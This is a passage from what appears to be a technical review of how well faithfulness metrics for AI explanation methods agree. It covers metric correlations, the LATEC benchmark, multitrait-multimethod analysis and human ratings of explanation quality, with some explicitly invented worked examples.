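The correlations in the table are computed across images for a fixed attribution method. Some predictions are easier to disturb than others, and an image whose score collapses whichever pixels are masked will have a large AOPC in both orders. Since a large AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, the orders can seem to conflict even when the same explanation scores better in both.

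In this constructed example, each number is a fall in the model's score for explanation method P or Q:

| Image | P, most relevant first | P, least relevant first | Q, most relevant first | Q, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to disturb | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Easy to disturb | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

P scores better than Q on every image in both orders, because its top pixels cause a larger fall and its bottom pixels cause a smaller one. P therefore ranks above Q on both metrics for every image. But if we hold the method fixed, as Tomsett and colleagues did, and flip the sign of the second metric, the correlation between the metrics across the three images is −1.

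The real data show signs of this effect. Heatmaps of frogs generally scored better than heatmaps of other classes when the most relevant pixels were masked first, and worse when the least relevant were masked first, as they would if frog predictions were easy to disturb. AOPC scores for different attribution methods also rose and fell together across images. When the most relevant pixels were masked first and the edge detector was left out, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67.

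Tomsett and colleagues treat this last result as a form of reliability. So does *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), where an image that scores high under one method is expected to score high under all of them. This consistency is a poor test of a faithfulness metric, because a metric that ignored the explanation and measured only how easily the prediction can be disturbed would pass it perfectly.

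Ranking the methods separately within each image avoids the problem. Tomsett and colleagues did this too, and measured how well the images' rankings agree using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC when it replaced the most relevant pixels first and used the average colour. This fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, and to 0.13 when random colours were also used instead of the average. F ranged from 0.04 to 0.18.

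That threshold comes from studies in which several raters judge the same thing. Here each image has its own heatmaps, and SHAP might really be more faithful on one image and deep Taylor decomposition on another. Even a perfect metric would then have a low alpha. A low alpha still means that the average ranking of methods is little help in deciding which heatmap to trust for a new image.

The averages themselves can still be very stable. If the rankings from two images correlate at r on average, the reliability of an average over k images is:

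reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we use alpha as a rough value for r, even 0.04 gives a reliability of 0.998 over 10,000 images. A metric could therefore rank the methods consistently on average even if it were almost useless for choosing between two heatmaps of one image. It could also rank them consistently for the wrong reason, as happened with the edge detector.

### Which image metrics group together

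Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of metrics for each method, then averaged over the methods. Most of these correlations were relatively low, including those among Sensitivity-n, infidelity and impact coverage, which adds a patch that fools the model and checks whether the heatmap highlights it.

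The metrics that did group together were variants of one procedure:

| Metrics compared | What differs between them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first | end of the ranking tested | strongly negative |
| Deletion by pixel and by segment | size of the unit removed | strong, especially on small images |
| One metric, constant and blurred masking | masking value | 0.78 to 0.92 |
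| One metric, constant and random masking | masking value | 0.54 to 0.85 |

The masking figures are for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Using the same masking value is not enough to make metrics correlate. In the main comparison, every metric that needed a masking value used the dataset average, and most pairs still correlated weakly. Because these metrics shared a value, the comparison can't show how much further the correlations would fall if each metric masked differently.

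The choice of masking values affected insertion more than deletion. With the most relevant pixels first, scores under constant and random masking correlated at 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion. This is probably because insertion with an early stop uses nearly empty images, in which most pixels are masked.

Gevaert and colleagues concluded that different masking values give largely redundant information. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of a similar size but concluded that the choice of value matters, because changing the masking colour changed which method ranked first. The two findings are compatible, since scores can keep nearly the same order across images while small shifts in them change the ranking of the methods.

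Gevaert and colleagues also treat the two removal orders as redundant because their scores have a strong negative correlation, and suggest computing only one. This is safe only if the correlation shows agreement, and they do not state whether they reversed either score before computing it. Under their formulas, a low score is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a high score is good when the least relevant are removed first. A negative correlation between these raw scores means that the metrics agree. If they reversed one score so that high was always good, a negative correlation means that the metrics conflict, and dropping one would hide the conflict.

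The second possibility seems more likely. Both scores average the model's logit after at most 15% of the pixels are masked, so both depend heavily on the logit of the original image. Suppose the original logit has a variance of 9 across images, and the average fall in the logit under each masking order has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the original logit or the other fall. The raw scores would then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, or −0.9 after reversing one of them. This correlation would come entirely from differences between the images' original logits, although only the falls depend on the explanation.

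When Gevaert and colleagues compared two methods directly, the metrics agreed much more. By most metrics, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less compute, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost all metrics. The metrics agreed less on methods that produce different kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, did well on some metrics, and methods that pick out individual pixels did well on others.

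Noise accounts for some of the low correlations. Gevaert and colleagues recomputed Sensitivity-n 100 times on the same images, using new random sets of pixels each time. On the datasets with large images, chance variation made up a much larger share of the total variance than in their segment-based version of the metric. Such noise lowers a metric's correlation with every other metric (see the first section).

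They recommend choosing metrics that have a high alpha and low correlations with one another. This avoids computing the same information twice, but a metric unrelated to faithfulness could also pass if it ranked methods consistently.

### Rankings of whole methods on tabular data

In a Capital One workshop paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) correlated rankings of explanation methods instead of scores for individual inputs. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of five tabular datasets. They explained the models with three attribution methods, each with four baselines (the reference inputs against which a method measures importance). They also included random explanations and, for the logistic regressions, each feature's exact contribution to the linear score.

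They ranked the combinations of method and baseline by three metrics:

- **PGI**, described earlier, which adds noise to the top k features and records the change in the model's output
- **the ablation curve**, which records how fast the model's performance falls as features are perturbed in order of importance
- **bottleneck distance**, which treats the explanations from each method as a cloud of points and prefers the method whose cloud is most like the others

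The rankings showed little consensus, whichever of three rank correlation coefficients they used.

This is weaker evidence for several kinds of faithfulness than it appears. Bottleneck distance measures only how similar explanations are to each other, so there is no reason to expect it to agree with a test of the model's behaviour. Barr and colleagues point out that it would probably select a bad explanation if most of the candidates were bad.

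PGI also failed a simple check in which Barr and colleagues took correct explanations of a logistic regression on their synthetic dataset and shuffled a growing share of them, matching them to the wrong inputs. Only the ablation curve got steadily worse as that share grew. Bottleneck distance did not separate the sets of explanations until about half were shuffled, and PGI did not change consistently with the amount of shuffling. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from metrics that don't work well, at least with these settings.

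PGI can rank the same explanations differently when its settings change. On a spam email dataset, one baseline had the best PGI for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. At one setting, PGI ranked random explanations above those with a median baseline.

### Similar explanations and restricted range

Metrics can agree on a ranking only if the explanations differ in quality. When researchers compare explanations of nearly equal quality, the correlation between metrics falls because most of the remaining variation is noise, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

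Suppose two metrics measure exactly the same property, each with an error variance of 1. If the true variance among the explanations is 4, the metrics correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the researchers keep only similar explanations and the true variance falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, even though the metrics are as accurate as before.

The logistic regressions in Barr and colleagues' study are open to this problem. If a model's linear score is c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … and the baseline is b, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give feature j an importance of cⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ). If the methods explain this linear score with the same baseline, their attributions differ only by sampling error, which then determines any ranking of them.

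Including a very bad explanation can raise agreement scores. The alpha values in Tomsett and colleagues' study were mostly higher with the edge detector included, because its rank was more consistent than those of the real methods. A high correlation over a set that includes random explanations may mean only that the metrics all give the random ones poor scores.

Restricted range does not explain every low correlation, since attribution methods often differ a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But different explanations can be equally faithful, so researchers cannot know the range of faithfulness unless they know how faithful the explanations are.

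### LATEC and the ranks of 17 methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger benchmark, LATEC, which covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether explanations stay stable under small changes) and three measure complexity. The data are photographs and other images, 3D medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as points in space. LATEC uses three datasets and three networks for each kind of data, which gives 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric. Klein and colleagues scored 50 inputs for each combination.

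They tested agreement separately for each explanation method. Each metric for a given criterion ranked the method against the others, and Levene's test checked whether those ranks varied less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For Occlusion, input × gradient, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27% of cases.

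The 27% is an average over all three criteria, weighted by the number of metrics, so it does not measure agreement on faithfulness alone. The complexity metrics almost always agree, and as 3 of the 20 metrics they could account for up to 15 of the 27 percentage points. For Occlusion, the faithfulness ranks alone never varied significantly less than random ranks. This does not prove that they were random, since a test on 11 ranks can easily miss moderate agreement.

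Klein and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between metrics to how the metrics work. Occlusion, an explanation method, covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output. On images, it ranks third of 17 methods on region perturbation, a metric that also masks patches, but sixteenth on pixel flipping and fifteenth on deletion, which remove pixels in finer steps. A metric can thus give a higher rank to an explanation method that works in a similar way, whether or not that method is more faithful.

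Metrics that resemble each other also tend to rank explanation methods alike. On images, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion correlate positively, as do two metrics that compare importance scores with changes in output. ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings, correlates negatively with the pixel-removal metrics. It is meant to correct for masked images looking unlike the training data. If that problem were small, ROAD's rankings should be similar to those of the older metrics. The negative correlation means that ROAD, the older metrics, or both rank methods largely by something other than the importance of the removed pixels.

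One can use LATEC's published ranks to calculate correlations across methods for the other two kinds of data. "Sufficiency" here means how often inputs with similar heatmaps get the same prediction, and involves no masking.

| Faithfulness metrics compared | 3D scans (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping and deletion | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.13 | 0.68 |
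| ROAD and deletion | 0.36 | −0.38 |
| Sufficiency and deletion | 0.54 | −0.79 |
| Average over all pairs of the 11 metrics | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Pixel flipping and deletion are nearly the same procedure and agree on both kinds of data. The other correlations differ between the two kinds of data, and two change sign. If two metrics measured fixed properties that tended to occur together, their correlation should not change from 0.54 to −0.79 when the data change, unless the networks or the set of methods made a large difference.

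The set of methods compared makes a large difference to the correlation. On point clouds, three of the 14 methods use the attention weights inside a transformer network. These three rank below all the others on deletion and above them all on ROAD. Removing them changes the correlation between ROAD and deletion from −0.38 to 0.25. Some of the contrast may come from the networks, because Klein and colleagues could apply these three methods only to transformers but averaged the others over three kinds of network.

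### Averaging ranks over metrics

Klein and colleagues respond to the disagreement by ranking methods on many metrics and averaging the ranks. For each method and metric, they standardise the scores, take the median for each dataset and network, and average the medians. They then rank the methods on each metric and report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Ranking stops a metric with a few extreme scores from dominating the result, and a high standard deviation indicates that the metrics conflict.

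An average of weakly correlated metrics can still measure a property they share. If each metric partly reflects that property and their errors are unrelated, averaging tends to cancel the errors. The earlier reliability formula applies, with k now the number of metrics and r their average correlation. The average of ten metrics that correlate at only 0.2 would have a reliability of 10 × 0.2/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 0.71. Psychological tests combine weakly related questions in the same way.

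On point clouds, LATEC's faithfulness metrics do not meet this condition. Their average correlation of 0.01 gives the mean rank a reliability of about 0.11, so a different selection of similar metrics could easily produce a different order. The average is low partly because some groups of metrics correlate negatively with each other. LRP Attention, an attention method, ranks in the top three on four metrics and tenth or lower on the other seven, so its mean rank of 8.9 falls outside both ranges.

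The main recommendation is also less well supported for point clouds. Klein and colleagues report that Expected Gradients is consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, but its mean faithfulness rank on point clouds is 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle rank of 7.5.

The results for 3D scans also show the danger of counting the same information more than once. Three of the 11 metrics, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation, rank all 17 methods identically. Their formulas differ, and on point clouds the first two correlate at only 0.13. The shared ranking also largely follows the order in which the table lists the methods, so it may come from tied scores or a processing error. Leaving out these three metrics moves DeepLIFT from fifth to first and LRP Attention from second to ninth. The other eight have an average correlation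 of 0.22, which gives their mean a more respectable reliability of 0.69. Even that may be too high, because pixel flipping and deletion share most of their procedure and probably some of their errors.

If each metric covers a different part of faithfulness, low correlations between them may not matter, but a score that combines them (a formative score) still needs a justification for its weights. Klein and colleagues lean towards this view of the metrics when they describe them as diverse perspectives, although they also say that the metrics approximate a common criterion. Equal weighting gives the most influence to whichever idea researchers have turned into the most metrics. In LATEC, several metrics remove features in order of importance, so the average depends heavily on how methods perform under that procedure.

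### Evidence from 2026

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored three explanation methods on 32 tabular datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They found that the scores seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features. Correlations that pool several datasets may therefore reflect differences between the datasets, just as correlations across images can reflect how easily each prediction is disturbed.

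Their methods and metrics also include a close match like the one between Occlusion and region perturbation. Feature Ablation, one of the methods, measures each feature's importance by replacing it and recording the change in output. One of the faithfulness metrics perturbs features and correlates the change in output with their importance. If both replace one feature at a time with the same value, Feature Ablation will get a perfect correlation by construction.

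Faithfulness metrics also disagree when language models explain their answers in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail metrics to explanations from four models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model, with an average of 48%.

Whether a 48% disagreement rate is high depends on how often two unrelated metrics would disagree. Unrelated metrics whose pass rates differ by d disagree in at most (1 + d²)/2 of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, 95 of about 310 explanations passed only the first metric and 63 passed only the second, so d is about 0.10 and the limit is 50.5%. The observed disagreement was 51.0%, so the two metrics agreed no more often than unrelated ones would. For Mistral-7B, the disagreement was 35.8%, which may be lower than chance, depending on how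 many explanations passed both metrics.

Shanklin and colleagues would not expect metrics to converge unless they test the same claim, and few of the comparisons in these studies meet that condition. The clearest ones change only the masking value, and their correlations across images range from 0.54 to 0.92. These correlations are high enough to suggest that the metrics measure the same property, but they also partly reflect how easily each prediction is disturbed, so they probably overstate how well the metrics agree about the explanations.

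## Separating the property measured from the procedure that measures it

Two metrics can correlate because they measure the same property or because they work in the same way. We can rarely tell which from the correlation studies, because they did not measure several properties with each of several procedures. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to distinguish these two explanations. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes it as partly an attempt to give researchers a practical method. Cronbach and Meehl had proposed checking a construct against a network of theoretical predictions, but they did not provide a practical procedure for doing so.

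To build the matrix, a researcher measures at least two traits (properties), each with at least two methods (procedures), then tabulates the correlations between all the measures.

### A worked matrix

Suppose researchers have heatmaps for 400 images and score each heatmap on faithfulness and robustness (stability under small changes to the input). They measure both properties with grey patches and again with random noise:

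| | Grey patches | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | cover the top-ranked regions and record the fall in the model's score | add strong noise to the top-ranked regions and record the fall in the model's score |
| Robustness | cover one small region, explain the image again and compare the two heatmaps | add faint noise to the whole image, explain it again and compare the two heatmaps |

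These are the invented correlations between the four measures:

| | Faithfulness, patches | Robustness, patches | Faithfulness, noise | Robustness, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, patches | (0.85) | | | |
| Robustness, patches | 0.62 | (0.80) | | |
| Faithfulness, noise | **0.30** | 0.12 | (0.80) | |
| Robustness, noise | 0.08 | **0.26** | 0.58 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. They replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* points out. The bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same property that use different procedures, and Campbell and Fiske's criteria mostly concern these correlations.

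| Criterion | Numbers to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bold correlations are clearly above zero and reasonably large | 0.30 and 0.26 | weak pass |
| They are higher than correlations between measures that share neither property nor procedure | 0.12 and 0.08 | pass |
| They are higher than correlations between different properties measured with the same procedure | 0.62 and 0.58 | fail |
| The properties relate to one another in the same pattern whichever procedures the researchers use | only one pair of properties | no test possible |

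The matrix clearly fails the comparison with measures that share a procedure, because the patch-based faithfulness score correlates more strongly with patch-based robustness than with noise-based faithfulness. Random error does not explain this, since correcting the bold correlations for unreliability raises them only to 0.36 and 0.32. The test of pattern needs at least three properties, because two properties have only one correlation between them.

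Scores could cluster like this if some heatmaps score well on a procedure regardless of how faithful they are. When researchers cover the top regions of a very broad heatmap, they hide the whole object, so the model's score drops sharply. A small patch also barely changes a broad heatmap. Broad heatmaps would therefore do well on both patch-based measures.

We can roughly estimate how much the property and the procedure each contribute to a score by assuming that the score is the sum of uncorrelated parts: one common to all four measures, one that depends on the property, one that depends on the procedure, and a remainder. If each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two measures equals the total variance of the parts they share.

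| Pairs of measures | Average correlation | Shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Different property, different procedure | 0.10 | common |
| Same property, different procedure | 0.28 | common and property |
| Different property, same procedure | 0.60 | common and procedure |

The property therefore accounts for 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18 of the variance and the procedure for 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The procedure's share, called the method variance, is nearly three times the property's.

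Researchers who collected only part of this matrix could reach opposite conclusions. A team that measured both properties with patches would find a correlation of 0.62 and might report that faithful explanations tend to be robust. A team that measured faithfulness with patches and robustness with noise would find a correlation of 0.08 and might report that the two properties are unrelated.

### Concepts in a small language model

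Li and colleagues built a matrix of this kind for concept-based explanations, which identify patterns inside a model instead of scoring the words of one input. For example, one of their concepts responds to compass directions. They define a concept as a function that takes h, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and returns the concept's activation. In the simplest case, the activation is v·h, where v is a fixed direction in the model's internal space.

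They worked mainly with the third of six layers in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Half of their 200 concepts were single neurons, and the other half came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-express the model's activations using only a few features at a time. They scored every concept on ten batches of text, totaling 327,680 tokens.

To measure faithfulness, they changed h and recorded how much the model's output changed. They had two ways of changing h. The gradient method takes a tiny step in the direction that increases the concept's activation fastest. Ablation moves h the shortest distance that brings the activation to zero:

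h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 1), then v·h is 4 and v·v is 2. Ablation subtracts (4/2)v = 2v from h, which leaves (1, −1), whose activation is 1 − 1 = 0.

They combined these two methods with four ways of recording the change in output:

| Recorded change | Gradient | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | dropped as unreliable | kept |
| Difference between the old and new output probabilities | not computed, too slow | kept |
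| Score of the token the model predicted | kept | kept |
| Score of the true next token | kept | kept |

All of these measures test dependence, because they score a concept as more faithful the more the output changes. They don't test whether a description such as "compass directions" is accurate.

To measure readability, Li and colleagues collected the tokens that activate a concept most strongly (the input side) and the tokens that the concept makes the model more likely to produce (the output side). A concept is readable if its tokens are similar in meaning. They measured similarity on both sides with embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words are close together. On the input side, they also tried two measures of how often the tokens occur together. Another candidate measure, LLM-Score, uses GPT-4 to describe a concept from a few examples and then predict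 the concept's activations from that description.

They required a reliability of at least 0.9. LLM-Score fell short when they repeated it, probably because GPT-4's answers vary from run to run. The gradient measure based on training loss and both word co-occurrence measures were too inconsistent across batches. The cut-off is less strict than it sounds, because combining batches increases reliability. If the consistency estimate uses all ten batches, a measure needs an average correlation of only about 0.47 between pairs of batches to pass.

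Ten measures remained, six of faithfulness and four of readability. Li and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of concept pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs of concepts in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two faithfulness measures | about 0.5 on average | about 75% |
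| Faithfulness and readability | 0.0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Input and output readability | below 0.15 | below 58% |

Tau usually gives lower values than the rank correlations in the last section. For example, one readability measure correlates with human ratings at 0.56 by tau and 0.70 by Spearman's coefficient. The tau of 0.5 between faithfulness measures is therefore fairly substantial, roughly equivalent to an ordinary correlation of 0.7. Two measures of the same property with reliabilities of 0.9 would correlate at about 0.9, so noise accounts for only part of the disagreement. Most studies in the last section did not report the reliabilities needed for this comparison.

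The average of 0.5 probably overstates how well different procedures agree. Li and colleagues found higher agreement between faithfulness measures that change h in the same way or record the same change in output. The six measures form 15 pairs, and nine share one of these two components. In two of the other six pairs, one measure records the score of the predicted token and the other the score of the true token. These scores are often the same because a well-trained model often predicts the true token. The remaining four pairs clearly differ in both components, so they provide the best evidence of convergent validity.

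### Input and output readability

The correlation below 0.15 suggests that "readability" covers two properties. A concept might respond to a tidy group of words but promote an unrelated jumble, or the reverse. Better evidence comes from another part of the study, in which three people rated the input and output readability of the same 200 concepts from 1 to 5. These ratings and the embedding measures give two properties measured by two very different methods. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the better of the two embedding measures:

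| | Human rating, input side | Human rating, output side |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding measure, input side | **0.70** | 0.24 |
| Embedding measure, output side | 0.23 | **0.80** |

The correlations for the same property (in bold) are about three times as high as the others. They are also well above the correlation between input and output readability when the embedding method measures both, even if all the figures use Kendall's tau. Li and colleagues do not report the correlation between human ratings of the two. Still, the reported correlations are good evidence that input and output readability are separate, because the distinction remains when the method changes.

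LLM-Score correlates at 0.67 with human ratings of input readability but at only 0.12 with ratings of output readability, so it is a poor general readability score. It may not measure readability at all. It tests whether a description predicts when a concept is active, which could equally be called the description's faithfulness.

### The missing comparison between faithfulness and readability

The low correlations between faithfulness and readability are harder to interpret because the measures differ in procedure as well as in the property measured. Every faithfulness measure in the matrix changes the model's internal state and records the effect on its output, while every readability measure compares the meanings of words. Li and colleagues take the low correlations as evidence that the two properties are distinct. In the invented matrix, however, correlations between different properties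 measured by different procedures were about 0.1, even though the same properties correlated at about 0.6 when measured by the same procedure.

Separating the two explanations would require measuring readability by changing the model. For example, researchers could strengthen a concept in the model, show people text it wrote before and after, and ask them to name what changed. If people's accuracy correlated weakly with the faithfulness measures, the case for two properties would be much stronger.

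The choice of concepts may have had the opposite effect. Concepts from the sparse autoencoder did better than single neurons on every measure Li and colleagues used to compare the two sources. If they pooled both sources when computing the correlations, faithfulness and readability could correlate across the 200 concepts even if the two properties were unrelated within each source.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other layers of Pythia-70M and one layer of GPT-2 small and found similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one layer. The repeats do not supply the missing comparison, because they used the same procedures.

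### Complexity metrics that agree almost perfectly

A high correlation is also hard to interpret when every measure uses much the same procedure. LATEC, a benchmark of explanation methods by Klein and colleagues, includes three metrics of complexity. Sparseness measures how unequal the importance scores in a heatmap are. The metric named complexity uses entropy to measure how evenly the importance is spread. Effective complexity counts the scores above a threshold.

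On images, all three complexity metrics rank the same method first and the same method last out of 17. On 3D scans, a method's ranks across the three metrics have an average standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the network, compared with 3.07 to 3.61 for faithfulness metrics. The complexity metrics agree less closely on scans when Klein and colleagues combine networks and datasets. Input × gradient then ranks second on two of them but twelfth on the third.

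Klein and colleagues were suspicious of this agreement. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, similar methods and attention methods score as complex on these metrics, although they look less noisy and more localised than most. The researchers point out that all three metrics treat each pixel independently and ignore its position.

It is easy to construct a case in which this matters. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels and two heatmaps, each of which gives equal importance to some pixels and none to the rest:

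| Heatmap | Sparseness (higher is simpler) | Complexity (lower is simpler) | Effective complexity (lower is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solid square of 400 pixels | 0.992 | 5.99 | 400 |
| 50 pixels scattered at random | 0.999 | 3.91 | 50 |

All three metrics rate the scattered pixels as simpler, though most people would probably find the square easier to describe. Moving the pixels around would not change any of the scores, because all three metrics measure only how concentrated the importance is. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are valid. A metric that counted the separate regions in a heatmap would be a better test, because it could rank the square as simpler.

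LATEC's robustness metrics show how quickly agreement can disappear when the formulas differ more. The local Lipschitz estimate and max sensitivity both measure how far an explanation moves when the input changes slightly. The relative stability metrics instead use the proportional change in the explanation, and compare it with how much the input or the output changed. These are the rank correlations across explanation methods, calculated from LATEC's published ranks:

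| Robustness metrics compared | Images | 3D scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate and max sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Relative input stability and relative output stability | above 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.42 |

On images, rankings of explanation methods based on the first two metrics would be unrelated to rankings based on the relative metrics. But an evaluator who used only one of these groups of metrics would conclude that robustness is a well-measured property.

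This may be method variance, but the two groups may also measure different properties. If an importance score rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the absolute change is tiny but the proportional change is 100%. Whether the explanation is stable depends on whether stability means a small absolute change or a small proportional one. Researchers can't use the matrix to settle this, because before they can build one they have to decide which differences between measures belong to the property and which to the procedure. The same question applies to sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measures of faithfulness.

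### Human ratings and halo effects

Researchers have also studied whether people distinguish between the qualities they rate in explanations. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a model to give a different output. One explanation told a woman that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. After exclusions, 196 people had rated each explanation on seven qualities and on overall satisfaction.

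Domnich and colleagues applied factor analysis to the seven qualities. This technique looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many measures. A loading shows how strongly a measure is related to a factor.

| Rated quality | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
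| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Understandability | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Complexity | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Share of variance | 40.5% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

Five of the seven qualities load mainly on the first factor. Domnich and colleagues conclude that people form one overall sense of whether an explanation is good instead of judging its fairness, consistency and completeness separately. This is plausible, but the same people gave all seven ratings on one questionnaire, so the method never varied. Some participants tended to give high ratings and others low ones, which raises the correlations among all the qualities even if each person can distinguish between them.

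Complexity seems to be independent of the other qualities, but this may be due to its scale. Participants rated the other qualities from 1 to 6, where higher was better, but rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Suppose explanations at either extreme get a satisfaction rating of 2 and those at 0 get a 5. Complexity then strongly affects satisfaction, but their ordinary correlation is zero because the rise on one side of the ideal cancels the fall on the other. Factor analysis uses ordinary correlations, so it would miss this relationship. The actual ratings show some of this pattern, with satisfied participants mostly choosing values near 0.

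Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, found even less separation between qualities. They showed 166 people two explanations of why an AI system had judged a product review to be genuine or fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other gave reasons written by a language model. For six reviews, participants chose the better explanation on six qualities, answering several questions about each quality.

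The questions about each quality agreed well with each other, so convergent validity was acceptable, but discriminant validity was not. After adjustment for measurement error, satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and decision support and trust at 0.96. The common Fornell–Larcker criterion requires a quality to be more closely related to its own questions than to any other quality. For satisfaction and understandability, the limits were 0.87 and 0.84, far below their correlation of 0.99. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating. They still analysed the six qualities separately because earlier research treats them as distinct, but they describe any differences as provisional.

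Cognitive load, or how much mental effort an explanation takes, was the exception, correlating at only 0.21 to 0.35 with the other qualities. But its questions asked which explanation was *more* demanding, while the rest asked which was clearer, more convincing or otherwise better. A participant who liked one explanation and chose it for every question would have given it a poor score on cognitive load. This would lower the correlations even if participants did not distinguish effort from the other qualities. In both studies, then, the questionnaire measured a seemingly independent quality differently from the rest.

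These ratings measure perceived quality, not faithfulness, which participants could not check. Naveed and colleagues designed their written explanations to match how people judge reviews, not to reproduce the system's internal decision process. Participants strongly preferred these explanations on understandability, and one question about understandability asked whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The studies therefore cannot show whether computed faithfulness metrics measure one property. They are more useful as a warning about catalogues such as the Co-12, because separate names and reliable questions do not guarantee that researchers are measuring separate qualities.

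### What a fully crossed study would need

Tomsett et al. and Gevaert et al. partly crossed claims with procedures by varying both the removal order and the masking value. A full study would need at least three claims, so that researchers could also compare the pattern of correlations across procedures. The claims could be that the named features are enough for the output, that the output depends on them, and that the importance scores predict the size of the changes. Researchers could test each claim using grey filling, blurring, and replacement content generated by another model.

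This design gives nine measures and 36 correlations between them:

| Pairs of measures | Number of correlations |
|---|---|
| Same claim, different filling | 9 |
| Different claims, same filling | 9 |
| Different claims, different filling | 18 |

The hypotheses in the first section imply that if faithfulness is one property, all 36 correlations should be high after correction for unreliability. If it is several properties, same-claim correlations should be higher than the rest. If procedures dominate, same-filling correlations should be higher.

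The study would also have to avoid the problems of earlier ones. Researchers should compare different explanations of the same prediction, all naming the same number of features. The explanations should vary widely in quality, and agreement among the measures should not depend on a few deliberately bad examples. Each of the nine measures needs a reliability estimate and its own random samples.

Like the filling, the choice of output score and the size of the masked regions can change the results, so researchers would have to vary these too or limit their conclusions to the settings they used. They would also need to test several models, since some may rely on redundant features far more than others.

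Analysing the matrix is difficult too. Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare correlations one by one and do not produce an overall estimate of method variance. Later researchers fitted statistical models that divide each score into trait, method and error. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh et al., 2026), these models often fail to reach a solution or do not clearly separate traits from methods. The paper instead applies Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to correlations between underlying variables, each estimated from several indicators. The design above would then need at least two versions of each of its nine measures.

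Even a matrix that met every criterion would not show what the measures have in common. Scores from grey filling and blurring might agree because both are higher for heatmaps that cover the main object in an image, whether or not the model relies on that object. To rule this out, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

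## Tests on explanations whose faithfulness is known

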